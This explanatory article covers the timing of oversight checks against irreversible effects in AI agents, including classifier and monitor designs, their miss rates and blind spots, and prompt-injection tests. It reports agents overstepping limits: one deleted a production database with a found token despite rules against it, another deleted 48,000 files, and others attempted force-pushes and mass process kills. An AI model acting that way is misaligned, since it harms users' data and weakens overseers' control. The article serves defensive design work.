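# Ordering of oversight checks and irreversible actions in tool-using AI agents

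## What does it mean for a check to come before or after an action takes effect?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. It acts through tools, which are functions that read a file, run a command, pay an invoice or send a message. A company that deploys an agent may use a fixed rule, a second model or a person to check those actions. The check can prevent harm only if it finishes while the system can still stop the action. A single tool call goes through several stages, often within a second or two, and people who say that a check comes "before the action" do not always mean before the same stage.

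### The agent loop and its five moments

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent as running in a loop. The model receives the task and a list of available tools, then either answers in text or requests one or more tool calls. The surrounding software runs those calls and returns the results to the model, which then answers or requests more calls. The loop ends when a response contains no tool call. A quick question may take two or three rounds, while a complex task may take dozens of calls.

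Engineers call the software surrounding the model the harness. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model only requests a tool call, while the harness executes the call and appends the output to the next prompt. The model's request is text, and nothing outside the agent changes until the harness acts on it. A preventive check can therefore run between the request and its execution.

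In an invented example, an agent in a company's accounts department reads a supplier's invoice and, 21 seconds later, requests a payment to the account number printed on it. The bank accepts the payment after one more second, and a confirmation email goes to the supplier a second after that. Thirty minutes later, a monitor, which is a second language model, reads the transcript and flags that the account number differs from the one in the company's supplier file.

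The payment and the email are effects, meaning changes that a tool call makes outside the agent. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) defines an effect as a change that an outsider could observe, so a write to the user's working directory counts but a temporary file inside the agent's own environment does not. Five moments surround each effect.

- The proposal is the model's request, at second 21 for the payment. It names a tool and its arguments.
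- The verdict is a check's answer, to allow or to refuse. In the story as told, no verdict exists until half an hour has passed.
- Dispatch is the step at which the harness hands the call to the tool. If nothing intervenes, it follows the proposal almost at once.
- The commit point is the last moment at which the system can still withhold the effect. For the payment it falls at second 22, for the email at 23.
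- The reply is the text that comes back to the model as the tool's result, for instance a line confirming the payment.

Researchers define the commit point slightly differently. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places it where the tool can no longer revoke the action by itself, such as when it has handed an email over for delivery. Khan adds that submitting a request to a gate does not yet count as executing it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) places the commit point of an external effect at the moment the system dispatches it to a service, user or network address. For the supplier payment, the two definitions can differ by up to a second. The example assumes that the bank drops a request if the sender withdraws it before acceptance, which puts the commit point at 22. A harness that cannot recall a request in transit has its last chance to stop the payment at dispatch, and a cautious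 designer would count from there. A committed effect is not necessarily permanent, since banks sometimes return money and backups restore files.

The reply is the easiest of the five to misread. In the ordinary loop it follows the commit point, so a success message means that the effect happened. Kairos, the system that Hempel and colleagues built, can instead hold an outgoing request and give the agent a stand-in reply, so that the agent can continue while the request waits for a decision. If the request is refused, the effect never happens, but the stand-in reply remains in the agent's context, so the monitor notifies the agent. A successful tool call in a transcript is therefore weaker evidence of a committed effect than it looks.

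According to Anthropic, when a check rejects a tool call before it runs, the model receives the rejection as the tool's result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The rejection applies only to that call, so anything the model tries next needs its own check.

### Blocking and asynchronous monitors

A blocking, or synchronous, monitor must return its verdict before an action can take effect. An asynchronous monitor reviews actions while the agent carries on, usually after the effects have committed. A very fast asynchronous monitor may often finish before the commit point, but nothing delays the effect when the monitor is slow. Khan describes a blocking gate as "an admission point, not a monitor racing completed actions". In Khan's design, a small piece of code around each tool asks the gate for a release and performs the external action only after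 receiving one, so the order is fixed in the code and does not depend on timing.

The same check can come before or after an action takes effect, depending on how it is configured. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, an input guardrail is a function that examines the user's initial request. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, it starts alongside the model and its tool calls by default, which saves time, but the model may already have run tools when the guardrail triggers. Another setting makes the same guardrail finish first, so it can stop the model before any tools run.

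Suppose someone adds a check to the supplier payment, and the check starts at second 21 and takes 1.5 seconds. If it runs in parallel with the payment, it returns its verdict at second 22.5, which is too late for the payment but in time for the email. One verdict can therefore come before one effect and after another, so we have to consider each effect separately. If the check blocks the payment instead, dispatch moves to second 22.5 and the bank accepts the payment at about second 23.5. The verdict cannot be late because the payment waits for it, but this delays every payment by 1.5 seconds, including the legitimate ones.

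Human approval works as a blocking check when the harness stops to wait for it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a run that records an interruption instead of executing the tool, returns a state that the application can store, and resumes from that state once someone has approved or rejected the call, whether that takes a minute or a day.

### Where a check can sit

A check can look at the agent's plan, a single tool call, an effect that the system has prepared but not yet released, or the record afterwards. Chen and colleagues use five stages, adding confinement during execution, meaning a sandbox that limits what a running command can touch. They observe that early checks can block an effect before it causes damage, while later ones can examine more of what the agent did but may no longer prevent it. This also applies to the four-stage division.

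A check at the planning stage could stop everything that follows, but it can examine only the user's request, the prompt and perhaps a list of intended steps. No file contents, changed data or outgoing messages exist yet. In the supplier payment example, the plan amounts to "pay this invoice", and a check would find nothing wrong with it.

A check on the tool call can examine concrete arguments, here an amount and an account number, and comparing them with the supplier file would catch the mismatch. Anthropic lets developers write a function, called a hook, that runs when the model requests a tool and can block or modify the call. Another hook runs on the result and can be used, for example, to keep an audit trail. The arguments don't show effects that depend on how the tool behaves. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that runs a routine-looking helper command while troubleshooting a checkout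 system. The command appends data to a sensitive file that governs remote logins, but nothing in the request shows this.

Staging closes part of that gap. The system lets the tool run but applies file changes to a private copy and holds outgoing messages in a queue, so the check can examine the actual changes before they affect anyone else. In another *Cordon* case, a cleanup command looks permissible because it stays inside the folder where the agent may work. The staged result shows that the command would delete more files than a limit allows, so the system discards the deletions.

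Staging also gives evidence time to appear. Hempel and colleagues describe an agent that follows an online guide while setting up a code repository and installs a small script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate guides ask for this, so refusing the script would break honest setups, but allowing it could leave a malicious one in place. Kairos holds the new script in the staged copy and lets the agent continue. When the script runs and tries to send out a private key, the monitor blocks the request, and the attempt makes the decision about the script easy. However, if the agent needs the real answer to a request before it can take its next step, as when it fetches a web page, the system cannot hold the request while the agent continues and must check it before sending.

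A check that reads the record afterwards has the most evidence: the whole transcript, every tool result, the bank's acceptance and sometimes the complaint that followed. It cannot prevent any effect already in that record, but it can stop the next payment or trigger a compensation, a second action that offsets the first, such as a refund. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* discussed this idea as "compromise recording", in which a reliable record that a breach has occurred replaces a mechanism that prevents it. For example, if the owners of a tactical plan learn that the enemy has seen it, they can draw up another. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the approach rarely suited computers, because a clever intruder can undo both the damage and the record of it. An agent that can edit its own transcript would raise the same difficulty, so the record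 has to be kept where the agent cannot change it.

| Check on the supplier payment | Verdict arrives | Payment (commits at 22 s) | Email (commits at 23 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the plan | Before 21 s | Could stop it, but has no reason to | Could stop it, but has no reason to |
| On the payment request, blocking | 22.5 s; the payment waits | Could stop it | Could stop it |
| On the payment request, in parallel | 22.5 s; nothing waits | Too late | Could stop it |
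| On the staged payment and email | Whenever the review ends; both wait | Could stop it | Could stop it |
| On the transcript | About 30 minutes later | Too late to withhold; could prompt a recall | Too late |

Chen and colleagues give a short formal argument for why a more intelligent check cannot always make up for an early position. Let $H$ be the full history of what the agent read, decided and did, and let $\pi_M(H)$ be the part of it visible to a monitor $M$. If a harmful history $H$ and a harmless history $H'$ look the same to the monitor, meaning $\pi_M(H) = \pi_M(H')$, then the monitor cannot reliably tell which one it faces, however intelligent it is. Checking later helps only if the monitor can see added history that distinguishes the two. For example, a filter that scans outgoing messages for passwords runs very late but examines only the message, so it can miss a secret that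 the agent has paraphrased.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 workflows, in each of which an unprotected agent carried out a risky effect. Stand-ins for existing types of defence stopped 14 of the effects before commit, detected 5 only after commit, and missed 26. Cordon, which stages effects and checks them together with the steps that led to them, stopped all 45. The researchers built the workflows around risks that span several steps, which favours their design, and the stand-ins imitate types of defence rather than running the actual products. The results show that the blind spots exist but are little evidence of how common they are.

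Kairos provides evidence on how much deciding too early reduces task completion. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks that include text planted to divert the agent, a strict version that refuses anything its rules cannot confirm as safe completed 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The full version, which defers those cases to a second model, completed 85.1%, with no measurable loss of security. Some of that gain comes from having a second model judge at all, so the figures do not isolate the effect of waiting. Hempel and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

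### Complete mediation and failing closed

Checking calls to a payment tool before they run does not stop the agent from paying through the bank's website if it also has a browser that isn't checked. Complete mediation rules this out by requiring every effect to pass through the monitor that performs the checks. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic wording, "Every access to every object must be checked for authority", and applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) applies the condition to agents by requiring the model to reach its tools and any untrusted source only through the monitor, which decides one request at a time.

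Partial coverage is common and often documented. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools from outside servers, connected through the Model Context Protocol, have to enforce their own limits. OpenAI likewise excludes hosted tools and several built-in local ones, including its shell tool, from the tool guardrails in its agent toolkit. A check on declared tools also does not control a script that the agent writes and runs. Hempel and colleagues address this by placing the monitor at the edge of a virtual machine, where scripts and tool calls become the same file and network operations.

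A system also needs a rule for when a check breaks, times out or is missing. It can fail closed, which means refusing the action, or fail open, which means letting it through. The argument for refusing goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "fail-safe defaults". A fault in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a fault in a mechanism that lists prohibitions tends to let something through, and nobody may notice. Kairos treats an unreadable answer from the deciding model as a refusal. OpenAI advises that cybersecurity agents fail closed if review times out or becomes unavailable.

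The term "fail-safe" can mislead here. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for a separate guardrails library describes a default "fail-safe mode" in which a guardrail that cannot run reports no violation and the system continues. In older usage, this is failing open. The stricter "fail-secure mode" raises an error instead.

Khan applies the same distinction to mediation itself. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool in the gate's code, the tool's action takes effect unchecked and nobody is alerted. If the operating system also blocks the tool from every network address except the gate's, the same mistake causes an error the first time the tool tries to reach the network.

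### In time, and about the right thing

A check can prevent an effect only if its verdict comes before the commit point and concerns the action that the system then executes. Suppose a blocking check on the supplier payment compares the account number with the supplier file at second 21.5 and approves. The payment tool then looks up the number again at dispatch, after somebody has altered the file. The verdict came before the commit point, but the money goes to an account that nobody checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault. The transcript monitor has the opposite problem because it reads the account number that the bank actually received, but does so half an hour after the bank accepted the payment. A logged approval doesn't establish either condition unless the log also records the time of commit and the exact action that the system carried out.

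## Where do deployed agent systems put their checks?

The most detailed public accounts cover two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both can hold a command until a person or a second model decides whether to allow it. OpenAI also runs a monitor that reviews its internal coding agents' actions after they have been taken.

### Permission prompts

In its manual mode, Claude Code shows the user a proposed command or file change and waits for approval before carrying it out. The user's decision therefore always comes before the action can have an irreversible effect. The weakness of this check is that the user may approve an action they should have rejected.

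Users accept nearly all of these prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the share as 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. A high rate is not a failure in itself, because most commands that a coding agent proposes are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. (They may also reject a plan simply because they would do the job differently.)

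Anthropic tested this more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work, and careful developers may do better. Low stakes do not explain the decline as easily, because they were the same throughout the session.

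Many users also remove the prompts, including for the commands most able to do damage. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips prompts. OpenAI noticed the same habit in its internal traffic, where a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python".

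Developers also write plain-language rules in the prompt or in a project file that the agent reads. Anthropic explains that such instructions shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows, so they are not checks. The harness enforces a separate list of permission rules. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a rule that denies a tool applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts.

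### Auto mode in Claude Code

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model classifier, instead of the user, decides whether to allow or block an action before it runs. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code lets many actions skip the classifier. It allows read-only tools, such as those for reading and searching files. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control. These edits take effect unchecked, so Anthropic is relying on the reversal window, the time during which someone can still undo an effect without too much effort or loss. The user's own rules also apply before the classifier, but auto mode sets aside very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python command. Everything else goes to the classifier, including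 shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the launch of subagents, which are further agents that take over part of a task.

The classifier originally read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they could not sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and it removed tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. As a result, the classifier cannot determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot distinguish a job the agent looked up from one it invented. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Showing it the tool calls alone produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

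The decision has two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags an action, the second stage rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. The second stage sees only flagged actions, so the only change it can make is to release some of them. Adding it therefore reduces false alarms but increases misses, as Anthropic's measurements show.

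| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent takes an overeager action when it tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. One agent, asked to "clean up old branches", set out to delete branches from the shared server when the user may have meant only the local ones. The 17% miss rate is about nine misses in 52 overeager actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also drew the 52 from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed.

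In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier checked the action in time and identified the danger, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history.

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the refusal includes an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the model and asks the user how to proceed. If there is no user interface, it ends the process.

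Two other parts of auto mode act after tool calls have run. A probe scans each tool result for planted instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent reads the result. The warning comes too late to stop the call that produced the result, but it can affect the agent's next step. When a subagent finishes, the classifier reviews the subagent's full history and attaches a warning if something looks wrong. This review cannot block any of the subagent's calls, which have already gone through the ordinary checks one by one.

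In the later figures, auto mode caught more dangerous commands than the people it replaces. Anthropic ran the classifier on the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and it blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review to auto mode would still have let 110 through. The experiment did not measure false alarms, though, and a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% in the table comes from a different sample and an earlier version of the classifier.

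Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so part of the gap may come from differences in the work. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research built synthetic attacks on the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Because the attacks were deliberately malicious, neither figure is an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

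Anthropic does not present auto mode as sufficient. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommends isolated environments, and the August post still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Codex and the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI describes an agent that must ask for approval before acting outside its sandbox. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and, in some configurations, write to its workspace, and those changes take effect without review. In a mode called Auto-review, a separate agent reviews approval requests in place of the user. Execution continues if the reviewer approves; otherwise, the main agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask.

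OpenAI reports that sessions in this mode stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives. Claude Code's human users approve 97%. An approval rate alone is therefore not enough to tell a careful reviewer from a tired one, and it is more useful to measure what happens to dangerous requests.

Anthropic, which makes auto mode, commissioned a test of both products from the evaluation company Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts to divert the agents with planted instructions. Anthropic reports that none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access, so Auto-review cut the success rate by roughly two thirds. The test provides little evidence of how much auto mode adds, because attacks on Anthropic's latest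 models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it.

### OpenAI's monitor of finished work

OpenAI also uses Auto-review on its own staff's agents. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a reviewer that receives the planned action and recent context and can approve a risky action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. The company disclosed in March 2026 that it also runs an asynchronous check behind this blocking one.

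At that time, the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the rest came mainly from unusual or local set-ups. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model used then, read the full conversation, including the agent's tool calls and written reasoning, and the system sent more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. This gave the monitor far more evidence than the auto mode classifier, which receives neither reasoning nor results. If such a monitor waits for a session to end, an action from the first few minutes of a long session can go unreviewed for hours.

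SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, summarised the monitor's first five months. The monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps) and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as some they had not. Because employees report only what they notice, this comparison doesn't show what share of problems the monitor missed.

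In the longer term, OpenAI aims to check actions before agents take them. A faster monitor could eventually do this, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. It would have to decide whether to block an action without the tool results that the current monitor reads.

Anthropic's nearest internal equivalent to OpenAI's monitor is a check that blocks actions before they run. Anthropic runs auto mode by default for its own staff and describes three actions that the mode's classifier stopped. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (units of a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. By the time of a review half an hour later, those jobs would already have been gone. Anthropic's safety pipeline that flagged customer sessions does work after the fact, but Anthropic doesn't give its coverage or delay in the August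 post, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's monitor.

### Two accidents that took seconds

A harmful effect can get through because no check covered it, because the check finished after the commit point, or because it finished in time but gave the wrong answer. A faster monitor helps only in the second case. Two accidents from 2026 show why the distinction matters.

On 24 April, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, Aquino (2026) interviewed the founder, Jeremy Crane, who watched the deletion happen in nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.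 It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single deletion request.

Cursor's system prompt and the project's own rules both prohibited what the agent did, according to Crane in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Both were text for the model to read, and neither could block the request. Crane also quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop destructive tool calls, but does not establish whether any guardrail checked this call.

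Railway had a suitable safeguard, but only in its dashboard. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, explains that a volume deleted through the dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, while the programming interface deleted it immediately. Railway staff knew of the difference, which an employee explained in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April. The interface checked the token before the commit point, and the token was valid. Crane had created it to manage web domains without realising that it gave access to the whole account. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the interface.

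The second accident is less certain because it rests on a developer's Reddit post. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post is no longer online. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, describes the accident and says nobody has independently confirmed the loss. The developer had asked Claude Code, running on Windows, to refresh a mirror, a copy of a project for trying out repairs. The existing script could not do it, so the agent wrote its own to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 7,332 from the old mirror and 48,218 from the live project.

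| Safeguard | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS: written rules for the agent | Before the proposal | Nothing enforced them |
| PocketOS: token check at Railway | Before the commit point | In time, but the token allowed too much |
| PocketOS: 48-hour recovery window | After deletion, dashboard only | Missing on the path that the agent used |
| 48,000 files: instruction to leave the original files alone | Before the proposal | Nothing enforced it |
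| 48,000 files: permission prompt or auto mode | Before the script ran, if either was on | Missing or wrong, depending on the mode |
| 48,000 files: the agent's warning to the developer | After the script had finished | Late |

Thirty minutes is 200 times as long as the PocketOS deletion and about 17 times as long as the file deletion. A faster monitor could have stopped the file deletion partway, but not the PocketOS deletion, which took a single request that couldn't be interrupted once Railway had accepted it. The file-deletion script deleted about 540 files a second, each with its own commit point. Assuming a steady rate, a monitor that halted the script after ten seconds would have saved about 50,000 files, with about 5,400 already lost.

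InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports the instruction to leave the original files alone and adds that ten earlier repair tasks had gone well. The published accounts do not specify the developer's permission mode. If prompts were off, the script ran without a check. If auto mode was on, the script should have gone to the classifier, because it ran as a shell command. The classifier could have read the script, but not the folder listing that might have revealed the junctions. The same script would have been harmless on a mirror without junctions, so this would be an example of the problem Chen and colleagues describe, in which a monitor cannot distinguish a harmful history from a harmless one. A person at a permission prompt would have had much the same difficulty.

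Anthropic now shows the classifier the state of the project's Git repository, its version-control record, before any command that could discard unsaved work. This helps the classifier judge what a Git command would destroy, but to judge a deletion script that follows junctions, it would need to know where the folders lead. The accident also exposed a weakness in relying on version control to make unchecked edits reversible. The script damaged the local Git history along with the files, and Antipov reports that the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

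## Which actions can be undone, and what must a sandbox hold back?

Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside a project without a check because version control can usually restore the old text. There is no comparable way to undo a bank transfer or a sent email. Whether a check must come before an action or can safely come after it depends on what someone could still do about its effects. Database researchers drew most of the useful distinctions decades before anyone built such agents.

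### Actions that a transaction cannot take back

A database transaction is a group of operations that either all take effect or all have no effect, a property called atomicity. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, divided these operations by what the system must do when a transaction fails. The system can ignore unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file. It must undo protected actions, such as changing a database record. Nobody can undo real actions, and Gray's examples of these include operating a cash dispenser or an airplane's wings.

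The system logs the old and new values for each protected action, and it undoes a failed transaction by working back through the log. It records each real action as an intention and carries it out only after the whole transaction commits. These waiting actions have sequence numbers, so if the system crashes while carrying them out, it can skip the completed ones when it restarts. Gray compares the log to the string Theseus followed out of the Labyrinth, which reversed his journey in but not his killing of the Minotaur.

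After a transaction commits, only another transaction can change its effects. If a company has underpaid someone, it pays the difference, much as a bookkeeper adds a correcting entry instead of altering the books. Gray calls such a correction a compensating transaction.

### Four classes for agent tools

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to the tools of AI agents. It sorts effects into four classes, based on whether a later action can undo the effect and whether the system can delay it. The class names used here are slightly plainer than the paper's.

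| Class | Meaning | Example | Usual handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A later action restores the earlier state at little cost | A change to a database record | Run at once; undo if the task fails |
| Reversible at a cost | A later action offsets the effect but leaves a fee or other loss | A hotel booking with a cancellation fee | Run at once; cancel if the task fails |
| Deferrable | The system can hold the effect back while the agent carries on | A file change in a private copy of a folder | Hold; then apply or discard |
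| Irreversible | No later action available to the operator can undo the effect | An email or a bank transfer | Hold until the task may commit |

The classes overlap because whether an action can be undone is separate from whether it can be delayed. An email is irreversible once sent, but a system can usually hold it until a check finishes. The hardest actions are those that can be neither undone nor delayed, such as buying shares at the current price. A blocking check on such a purchase has to finish before the price moves.

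Whoever connects a tool to the system assigns its class, and the scheme fails if that class is wrong. If a developer marks a bank transfer as reversible, the transfer goes out immediately. A single label also leaves out details that the blogger miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, suggests recording: how long an effect stays reversible, who sees it in the meantime, what else it triggers and what is lost by reversing it. A deleted Google Calendar event can be restored from the trash for 30 days. Colleagues may read a Slack message before the agent deletes it. An employer can withdraw a job offer but would lose considerable trust.

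### Payments, emails, backups and secrets

Suppose a shop's agent charges a customer twice and then refunds one charge. The refund returns the money, so the charge was reversible, but the customer may have been overdrawn for a few days. The supplier payment from the first section, however, went to someone else's account, and the company can only ask the bank or the recipient to send it back. A designer should treat that payment as irreversible because the company cannot reverse it by itself.

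Gmail's "undo send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds before it leaves, so it delays the commit point rather than reversing a send. With a 30-second hold, the confirmation email in the supplier example would leave at second 53 instead of second 23. That would give a fast monitor time to stop it, but the transcript monitor would still be almost half an hour late. Once an email has left, recalling it depends on the recipient's mail system and on nobody having read it. Sending a correction is compensation, since the recipient then has both messages.

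A backup makes deleting a storage volume reversible only if the same deletion can't reach the backup. In the PocketOS accident, according to Crane, a single request deleted the database and all its volume-level backups.

The case also shows that whether an action can be undone depends on who is trying to undo it. The customer had "no way to undo it", in Railway's words, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, but Railway could still recover the data. An operator planning safeguards should count only the recovery steps it can take itself or that the provider has promised to take.

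If an outsider reads a password, the company can compensate by changing it, which stops further use but does not retrieve anything the outsider has already copied. Some secrets, such as a patient's medical history, cannot be replaced, so a check on an outgoing message that contains one has to finish before the message is sent.

### Compensation and sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) made compensation a general method in *Sagas*. Long transactions held database resources and delayed shorter ones. The paper proposes writing a long transaction as a sequence of small ones, called a saga, that other transactions can run between. The database system guarantees that either the whole saga completes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

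Write the steps as $T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n$ and their compensations as $C_1, C_2, \ldots, C_n$. If $T_4$ fails before taking effect, the usual order of events is

$$T_1,\; T_2,\; T_3,\; C_3,\; C_2,\; C_1.$$

Gray had already described such a case, in which a human travel agent books flights, a car and a hotel. Each company considers its booking finished, so if the customer cancels the trip, the travel agent has to cancel the bookings one by one. Gray suggested that each step return the name and details of its compensation, which the system would keep in a log. Where no automatic compensation exists, the log entry might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

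A saga, unlike a single transaction, lets others see unfinished work. Each step commits by itself, so other people can act on it before the saga ends. If the travel agent books a hotel's last room and cancels an hour later, the room is free again, but the hotel may have turned away another guest. In the supplier example, the confirmation email might lead the supplier to ship goods before anyone corrects the payment.

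Compensation must also preserve other people's changes. Suppose a shop has 10 chairs in stock. An agent reserves 3, leaving 7, and then a customer buys 2, leaving 5. If the system cancels the reservation by restoring the old value, the stock record returns to 10 and omits the customer's purchase. If it adds 3 instead, the record shows 8. Gray recommends the second method, logging the change and not just the old and new values. It works for quantities that people only add to or subtract from, and Gray did not know how far it would generalise.

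arc42's *Saga Pattern* lists several ways in which compensation goes wrong. A compensating action can itself fail, in which case the system retries and eventually calls a person. A slow payment can go through after the system has given up on it and issued the refund. An irreversible step can also come too early. arc42 advises making a payout or an email the pivot, the step after which the saga can only go forward, or placing it later still. The order of steps therefore determines how much a late objection can save. If an agent's task has five steps and only the last is irreversible, a reviewer who objects after the fourth can still have all of them reversed, provided the compensations work.

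### What a snapshot restores

A snapshot saves the state of a sandbox so that the system can restore it later. The system has to restore the files and the running programs together. If it restores only the files, a program may still hold text in memory that no longer exists on disk.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that saves both files and the agent's process by recording only what has changed. For files it uses copy-on-write, which leaves the original alone and copies data only when a program modifies it. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of changes and adds an empty one on top. To roll back, it switches to an earlier stack of layers. It also keeps a frozen duplicate of the agent's process and restores the process by copying that duplicate. In the coding searches the researchers studied, an average step changed about 12% of process memory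 and 0.005% of the file system, so there is little to save each time.

The researchers compared DeltaBox with two existing sandboxes on a coding benchmark in which an agent repeatedly backtracks.

| Sandbox | Time to save a checkpoint | Time to restore one |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B, self-hosted | 1,072.0 ms | 424.7 ms |

DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the language model, so saving does not slow the agent down. If the system has discarded the frozen duplicate to free memory, a restore takes 9.29 milliseconds. At these speeds, an operator can save a checkpoint after every step, but the timings don't show whether someone will notice a mistake in time to use one.

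A snapshot may also cover less than a user expects. DeltaBox restores files in the task's repository but not files elsewhere in the same virtual machine. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes saving the agent's workspace with Git and restoring only the paths that the system tracks. In the accident with 48,000 files, a snapshot of the mirror folder would not have restored the live project that the junctions led to. Restoring a snapshot also restores a database if the snapshot includes both the database's files and its processes, but a database that the agent reaches over a network stays as the agent left it.

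*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends rollback to a remote database by combining snapshots with compensation. A program between the agent and the database turns each change into a single transaction that copies the affected rows, makes the change and records which rows it touched. To roll back, Planarian works through the requests in reverse order, restoring the old rows and removing the new ones, and then restores the sandbox. If it cannot make a request reversible in this way, it rejects the request before it runs.

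On 50 database tasks, this added 3% to the total time. The prototype handles only SQL, the standard database language, and Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else is changing the data the agent uses. If someone else is, restoring old rows could erase their update, as with the chairs. Planarian therefore suits an agent with its own database better than one working on a company's shared records.

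Few systems offer any form of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that 27 of the 435 works it coded exposed a rollback mechanism. Most of the works surveyed are probably about memory rather than undoing actions, so the figure is a poor guide to deployed products.

### Branching workspaces

Snapshots also let an agent try several approaches from the same starting point. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) gives the example of chip design, where an agent keeps an interactive tool open while it makes and tests changes. If it has to relaunch the tool for each alternative, it either explores fewer of them or uses far more time and memory. DeltaBox can copy one running sandbox into up to 64 branches, taking 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds per branch.

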